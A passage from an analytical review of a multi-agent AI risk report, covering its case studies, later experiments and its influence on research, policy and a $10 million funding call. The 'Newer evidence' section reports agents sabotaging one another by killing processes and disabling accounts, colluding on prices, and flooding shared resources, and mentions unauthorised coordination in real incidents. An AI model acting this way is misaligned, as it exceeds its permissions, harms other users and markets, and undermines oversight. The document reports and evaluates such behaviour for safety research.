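Hammond and colleagues illustrate destabilising dynamics with the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. In one passage they blame a feedback loop among trading programs. In their case study, however, they note that later studies found that the programs did not cause the crash, although they made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market.

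If something else started the 2010 crash, the analogy is weaker, because the crash would show how quickly automated systems can amplify a shock but not that their interactions can create one. The programs involved were also narrow trading tools. Agents built on language models can negotiate or ask a person for help, which might prevent some crashes, but their behaviour may also be harder to predict.

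The other historical case study is further from the report's subject, because neither of its two examples involved several AI agents adapting to each other. The first is a Soviet system designed to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. The second is an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003. Its operators had a minute to override it but chose to trust it. Both examples show the danger of commitments that people cannot easily reverse or are reluctant to question.

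Emergent agency has no case study, as Hammond and colleagues admit in a footnote. They mention a swarm of simple robots that builds structures without central control, much as termites do, but they know of no example of collective agency that involves advanced AI agents or poses an obvious risk.

### Newer evidence

Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most of the risks they describe had not yet emerged. The broadest set of newer experiments is in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), which covers groups of agents running on the company's Claude models.

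One of these experiments supports the conflict category. Anthropic gave three copies of the same model access to a shared program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon treated each other's work as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage it, for example by shutting down other agents' processes and disabling their accounts. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, but with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never reached a settlement.

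As in the driving experiment, the researchers gave the agents incompatible instructions, but the setup did not require sabotage. The agents could have stopped and asked a person which language to use, and some eventually did. This makes the result stronger evidence of a harmful tendency than the driving experiment. It is also relevant to the report's warning that more capable agents may make conflict worse, because greater ability helped agents both to win fights and to end them. The most peaceful model was a newer one, but Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce.

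Anthropic's evidence on collusion is simpler. Three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents watched the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic doesn't state how many times it ran the experiment or how much buyers would have lost, so the experiment shows that these agents can collude but not how much harm this would do.

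*Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer numbers on collusion. The researchers simulated a market in which two firms run by language models decided how much of several products to make. In a Cournot market like this one, prices depend on the firms' total output. The firms can collude without communicating if each specialises in different products and leaves the rest to its rival. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each set of rules. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs with no rules against it, and a written ban in the models' instructions did not reliably reduce it. When a separate system monitored the market and enforced penalties, the rate fell to 5.6 per cent, or 5 of the 90 runs. The researchers were testing their own proposal, but the result fits the argument in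 Pierucci and colleagues' companion paper that collusion calls for a change of incentives.

The evidence is mixed for miscoordination, which Hammond and colleagues expect to fade as agents communicate better. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a computer game together. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few made it into the game, often because they clashed with other changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most clashes by rarely working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. This is the kind of progress the report predicts, although all the games were bad.

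A simpler task tested information asymmetries, and better communication did not solve it. Four agents discussed and then voted on a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but combining these with the facts each agent held privately pointed to the right one. Over 400 episodes, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17 to 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right, so the groups failed because they did not share or use what they knew, even though their interests did not conflict.

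Other results support the report's concern, listed under network effects, that many copies of one model may fail together. In one test, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their version of a project the same name. That was harmless, but the same tendency to act alike caused trouble when agents shared a queue for computing jobs. They flooded it with requests up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. Anthropic expects agents in the outside world to vary more, since they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on Claude, so the experiments may exaggerate this risk.

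Emergent agency still has the least support. The closest result comes from 45 agents that searched software for security flaws, shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. They built their own tools, began to specialise and found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text and could search more of the code. In the areas both searched, the two methods found a similar number of flaws for the same amount of text, so it is unclear whether organising itself made the group more capable.

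*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, August 2026) adds to the laboratory evidence by arguing that several threats foreseen in the report have since appeared in real incidents, including unauthorised coordination between agents. If so, the report's statement that most of its risks had not yet emerged is becoming out of date. Anderson is a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, so this is the publisher's assessment of its own warnings. He also acknowledges that many details of one of the main incidents are still unclear and that outside investigations are continuing.

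## What the report influenced

At the report's launch, the Cooperative AI Foundation said it wanted to provide a foundation for further research and help policymakers deal with the risks. A citation is weak evidence of success, because it shows only that somebody knew of the report. It is stronger evidence if somebody uses the report's categories to sort cases, build an argument or design a test. The strongest evidence is documentation that the report led to a decision or a budget.

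Some of the work that followed the report was by its own authors. That work carried the report's ideas forward but doesn't show that they persuaded anyone else. Responses from outsiders may also have had other causes. Companies deployed many more agents in 2025 and 2026, which would have drawn attention to the subject even without the report.

### Use in research

No reliable count of the report's citations is available. A count would be a poor measure of influence anyway, since a paper that mentions the report once would count as much as one built on it. Three papers from 2026 show how widely use of the report varies.

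*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, published in May, makes the least use of the report. The survey covers 40 tests of whether agents behave safely, and it cites the report in a single sentence, for identifying seven risk factors. It doesn't list the seven or sort any tests by them. Multi-agent risks are one of the survey's ten categories of danger, but the researchers took those categories from four other surveys.

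Their categories also differ from the report's. They define collusion as agents working together to get round safety rules that apply to each of them, which would not obviously cover two shops that keep prices high. They put malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another under a separate heading, although the report would treat these as multi-agent security. They ran twelve models through four of the tests to see whether the safety rankings agreed, but none of those tests came from the multi-agent category. The survey therefore shows no influence from the report beyond citing it.

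Pierucci and colleagues relied much more on the report in January. They start from its three failure modes and argue that miscoordination needs shared standards, while conflict and collusion need different incentives. They then propose a "governance graph", a public set of rules that lists the states an agent can be in, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the behaviour that moves it from one state to another. A penalty works if it is larger than anything the agent could gain by breaking the rule.

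In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, for example, an agent that defects against a cooperative partner gets 5 instead of 3. A fine of 2.5 for defecting reduces the 5 to 2.5, so the agent does better by cooperating. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0 by cooperating and 1 minus 2.5, or −1.5, by defecting, so cooperating is again better. This assumes that the monitor catches every defection. If it catches only half of them, the fine has to exceed 4 to outweigh the gain of 2 from defecting against a cooperative partner. The two self-driving cars, by contrast, need only a rule about which side to use. The report's categories help a designer identify which cases call for penalties.

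Pierucci and colleagues would probably have written their paper without the report, though. They base their proposal on *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper about advanced abilities that emerge from networks of specialised agents, and present it as a response to that paper's call for tests and governance standards. They use the report's vocabulary for one step of their argument.

In the companion paper on market collusion, Pierucci and colleagues suggest that separating the risk factors from the failure modes gives designers concrete targets. For example, public logs could reduce information asymmetries, and penalties that rise in published steps could address commitment problems. They tested a system with both features in a simulated market taken from a 2024 study by other researchers. They compared the whole system with a written ban and with no rules, so the results can't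 show whether the logs or the graduated penalties made the difference.

The same nine people wrote both papers, so they count as one case of uptake. Members of this group also wrote *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* and *Draining the Energy Commons*, which use or discuss the same kinds of categories. None of the nine was an author of the report, so they are the clearest example of outsiders using its categories. But much of the visible academic use comes from one circle of researchers, based mainly in Rome.

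Outside research, the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarised the report for business readers, but misnamed its publisher as the "Cooperative AI Institute". The firm picked examples that a company could recognise, such as an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. It also repeated a result from research that the report reviews, in which individual models asked to write insecure code succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, but two models used in combination succeeded 43 per cent of the time.

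The summary covers all three failure modes but has headings for only five of the seven risk factors, leaving out selection pressures and destabilising dynamics. It also repeats the report's overstated claim that the news-rewriting experiment shows AI edits adding inaccuracies and bias. Readers who rely only on such summaries can't check the report's conclusions.

### Use in policy

The foundation's first effort after publication was a one-hour seminar on 26 June 2025, which opened a monthly series. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI* (2025) lists Gillian Hadfield and Michael Dennis as speakers, with planned contributions from Lewis Hammond and Jakob Foerster. They planned to cover how multi-agent risks fit into wider work on AI safety and governance, how failures come about and what might prevent them. All four co-wrote the report, and Hadfield was by then the foundation's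 chair. The foundation sought influence through the seminar and through the abridged draft it had sent to the European Union's consultation in 2024, but neither shows that anybody acted on the report.

The clearest citation in a policy document is in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a review of research priorities in AI safety published in July 2026. It includes a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents, which cites the foundation's work for one point, that commercial sensitivities make it hard for companies to test their agents together. The companion report also advises that finding problems that arise between agents may require several developers to coordinate.

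That advice is close to the report's recommendation of joint testing, but the Singapore document cites the report only for the obstacle. The wording is also mild, since "may require" creates no obligation. The report was one of several sources for the passage, which also draws on suggestions from Amazon's cloud business and the AI company Perplexity about how to measure interactions between agents.

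Singapore AISI describes some early cooperation between rivals. Anthropic built a testing tool called Petri, in which one AI agent creates realistic situations for the model under test, language models score what happens, and people review the most worrying cases. Anthropic used it in a joint exercise with OpenAI, and Britain's AI Security Institute used it in its own tests. Sharing a tool is easier than the joint testing the report asks for, because companies can share one without showing each other an unreleased product.

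The foundation's largest documented policy effort since the report began with a workshop in Paris in 2026. It organised the event with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, at the conference of the International Association for Safe & Ethical AI. In September it published a memo based on the discussions. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, the proposals cover five areas:

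- **Identification:** standard IDs for agents and registries of models, so that investigators can trace an action to whoever is responsible.
- **Evaluation:** tests of how agents behave with other systems, including tests for conflict, collusion and adversarial influence.
- **Monitoring:** continuous checks, with automatic containment that works as fast as the agents do.
- **Reporting:** ways to report incidents before they grow into wider failures.
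- **Incentives:** liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards that reward responsible behaviour.

Much of this resembles the report's recommendations, such as joint tests and automatic pauses. The announcement doesn't mention the report, so any connection has to be inferred from the similar content and the people involved in both. Joel Leibo, who co-led the report's section on conflict, commented on drafts of the memo. Marta Bieńkiewicz of the foundation, who announced the memo, had commented on drafts of the report.

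The memo therefore probably continues the report's work, but it is weak evidence that the report changed anyone's mind. Brookings, a newly involved think tank with no documented part in the report, helped organise a workshop on the report's subject, which brought in specialists in law, ethics, industry and public policy. Showing an effect on policy itself would require a regulator or a large purchaser to adopt one of the proposals.

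### The $10 million research call

The strongest evidence of the report's influence concerns funding. On 11 June 2026 the foundation and three partners offered up to $10 million for research on large groups of AI agents that act for different principals. The partners were Google DeepMind, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* also names Google.org, Google's charitable arm, as a supporter.

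The call offered grants of up to $300,000 for exploratory projects and $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious ones, with each project lasting one or two years. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* allowed universities and nonprofits in any country to lead projects, but companies could take part only as partners. Reviewers would also consider whether commercial interests were likely to solve the problem a project addressed anyway.

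Schmidt Sciences' research agenda, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, lists the report as one of three recent papers that inspired the funding call. It also cites the report for its central premise, that work on the safety of individual models is not enough. Of the known documents, this agenda connects the report most directly to a budget.

Each of the three listed papers came from an organisation behind the call, so the list is limited evidence of the report's influence. Google DeepMind produced *Distributional AGI Safety*, ARIA wrote the plan for its own Scaling Trust programme, and the foundation published the report. The list may reflect what each partner contributed to the project as much as what persuaded them to start it. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) refers readers to the company's own 2025 research and doesn't name the report.

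Three of the report's authors, Sébastien Krier, Matija Franklin and Lewis Hammond, also worked on the call. Their involvement makes it more plausible that the report's ideas shaped the agenda, but it also means that the call is not independent uptake of the report.

The report is more likely to have helped persuade Schmidt Sciences than any other partner, because Schmidt Sciences manages the call and none of the three papers is its own. One author, Hadfield, holds a Schmidt Sciences fellowship, but nothing suggests that she had a part in the decision. The announcements don't explain why Schmidt Sciences joined or how the partners divided the cost. If the foundation provided most of the money, the call mainly reflects its priorities and those of its donor, but if the other partners provided most of it, the report may have helped bring new money into the field.

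The research topics give another way to check for influence. Six of the report's seven risk factors have a clear counterpart in the call.

| Risk factor in the report | Related topic in the call |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | What to reveal to which agents |
| Network effects | How failures spread and how a group's structure affects its safety |
| Selection pressures | No topic of its own |
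| Destabilising dynamics | Circuit breakers and limits on how often agents can act |
| Commitment and trust | Reputation systems and promises that need no outside enforcer |
| Emergent agency | Theories and tests of collective goals and abilities |
| Multi-agent security | How attacks pass from one agent to another |

The match suggests that the report may have influenced the call, but it doesn't show how much. Researchers had studied many of these problems for years, and the call cites work on interacting computer systems from the 1980s and 1990s. It also groups the topics by the kind of research needed, not by failure mode or risk factor.

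The call from Schmidt Sciences and its partners takes up only the parts of the report's subject that suit a technical programme. It excludes agentic inequality, which the report discusses as an ethical problem, and purely philosophical or policy work. It also rules out solutions that depend on one overseer controlling all the agents, since nobody has that power when the agents belong to different owners.

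They also asked for better evidence than the report could offer. The call gives special weight to realistic test environments, because progress on the other topics is hard to measure without them. Applicants are supposed to explain under which real conditions people should and shouldn't trust a simulated result. Simple games are out of scope unless the researchers have a credible way to extend the findings to realistic agents with tools and lasting memory, so another version of the fishing-lake simulation would need a much closer link to real deployments. Emergent agency, the risk factor with the least evidence, accounts for two of the five suggested directions in the part of the agenda on agent networks. Funding that research is reasonable, but the funding isn't evidence of how likely the risk is.

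The partners expected to announce the grants in autumn 2026, but no public list of winners had appeared by early December. So far the report has a documented link to the grant budget, but not to any research funded from it.

There is no good evidence that the report changed the foundation's own grant priorities. Granted AI's *Cooperative AI Foundation 2026 Research Grants for Multi-Agent AI Safety*, a funding directory entry, lists the monitoring of changing agent networks as a priority, which would fit the report. But the entry also lists AI that helps people cooperate, which the $10 million call excludes, so it probably mixes the call's priorities with those of the foundation's separate grants. Even if the list were accurate, we would need to compare it with an earlier one to show a change.

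### Criticism

Few people have publicly criticised the report as a whole in detail. Most who have written about it summarise it or borrow from it. The main published objection, from Pierucci and colleagues, is about what should count as a failure.

The report suggests that governing people's AI agents could make it easier to manage and represent the interests of the people behind them. Gilbert + Tobin comments that some would call this social control, while others might see it as a way to strengthen existing legal and social rules. The firm doesn't take the point further, but the worry about social control is serious. If everyone shops, negotiates and applies for jobs through an agent, a government can restrict what people do by setting rules for the agents, without addressing the people directly.

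The lack of criticism doesn't mean that experts agree with the report. Many of the people best qualified to review it are among its 44 authors. A list of possible dangers is also hard to refute, because a critic would have to show that the dangers could never occur.

The report has sections on governance and ethics as well as safety, so a critic would be only partly right to call it mainly technical. But most of the risk factors come from game theory, network science and computer security, and the report has less on which institutions could make rival companies cooperate. The Paris workshop, with its lawyers and policy specialists, was better suited to that question.

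The report also covers many topics in little depth. It has thirteen main sections in 96 pages, including the references, or about seven pages per section. That has been enough for its uses so far. The Singapore document uses one point about testing, and Pierucci and colleagues use three definitions. Someone designing a defence against collusion will need more, such as the later study by Idowu and colleagues of how people prevent collusion among themselves.

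The lack of likelihood estimates is a more serious limitation. A company that can run only two tests cannot learn from the report which two to run. At the launch, the foundation acknowledged that researchers would need new methods to find out how likely and severe the risks are. Precise figures would have been unjustified in early 2025, when most of the risks had not yet appeared. But Hammond and colleagues could have asked all 44 authors to rank the risks and published the spread of their answers, which would have taken little effort and shown where the experts disagreed.
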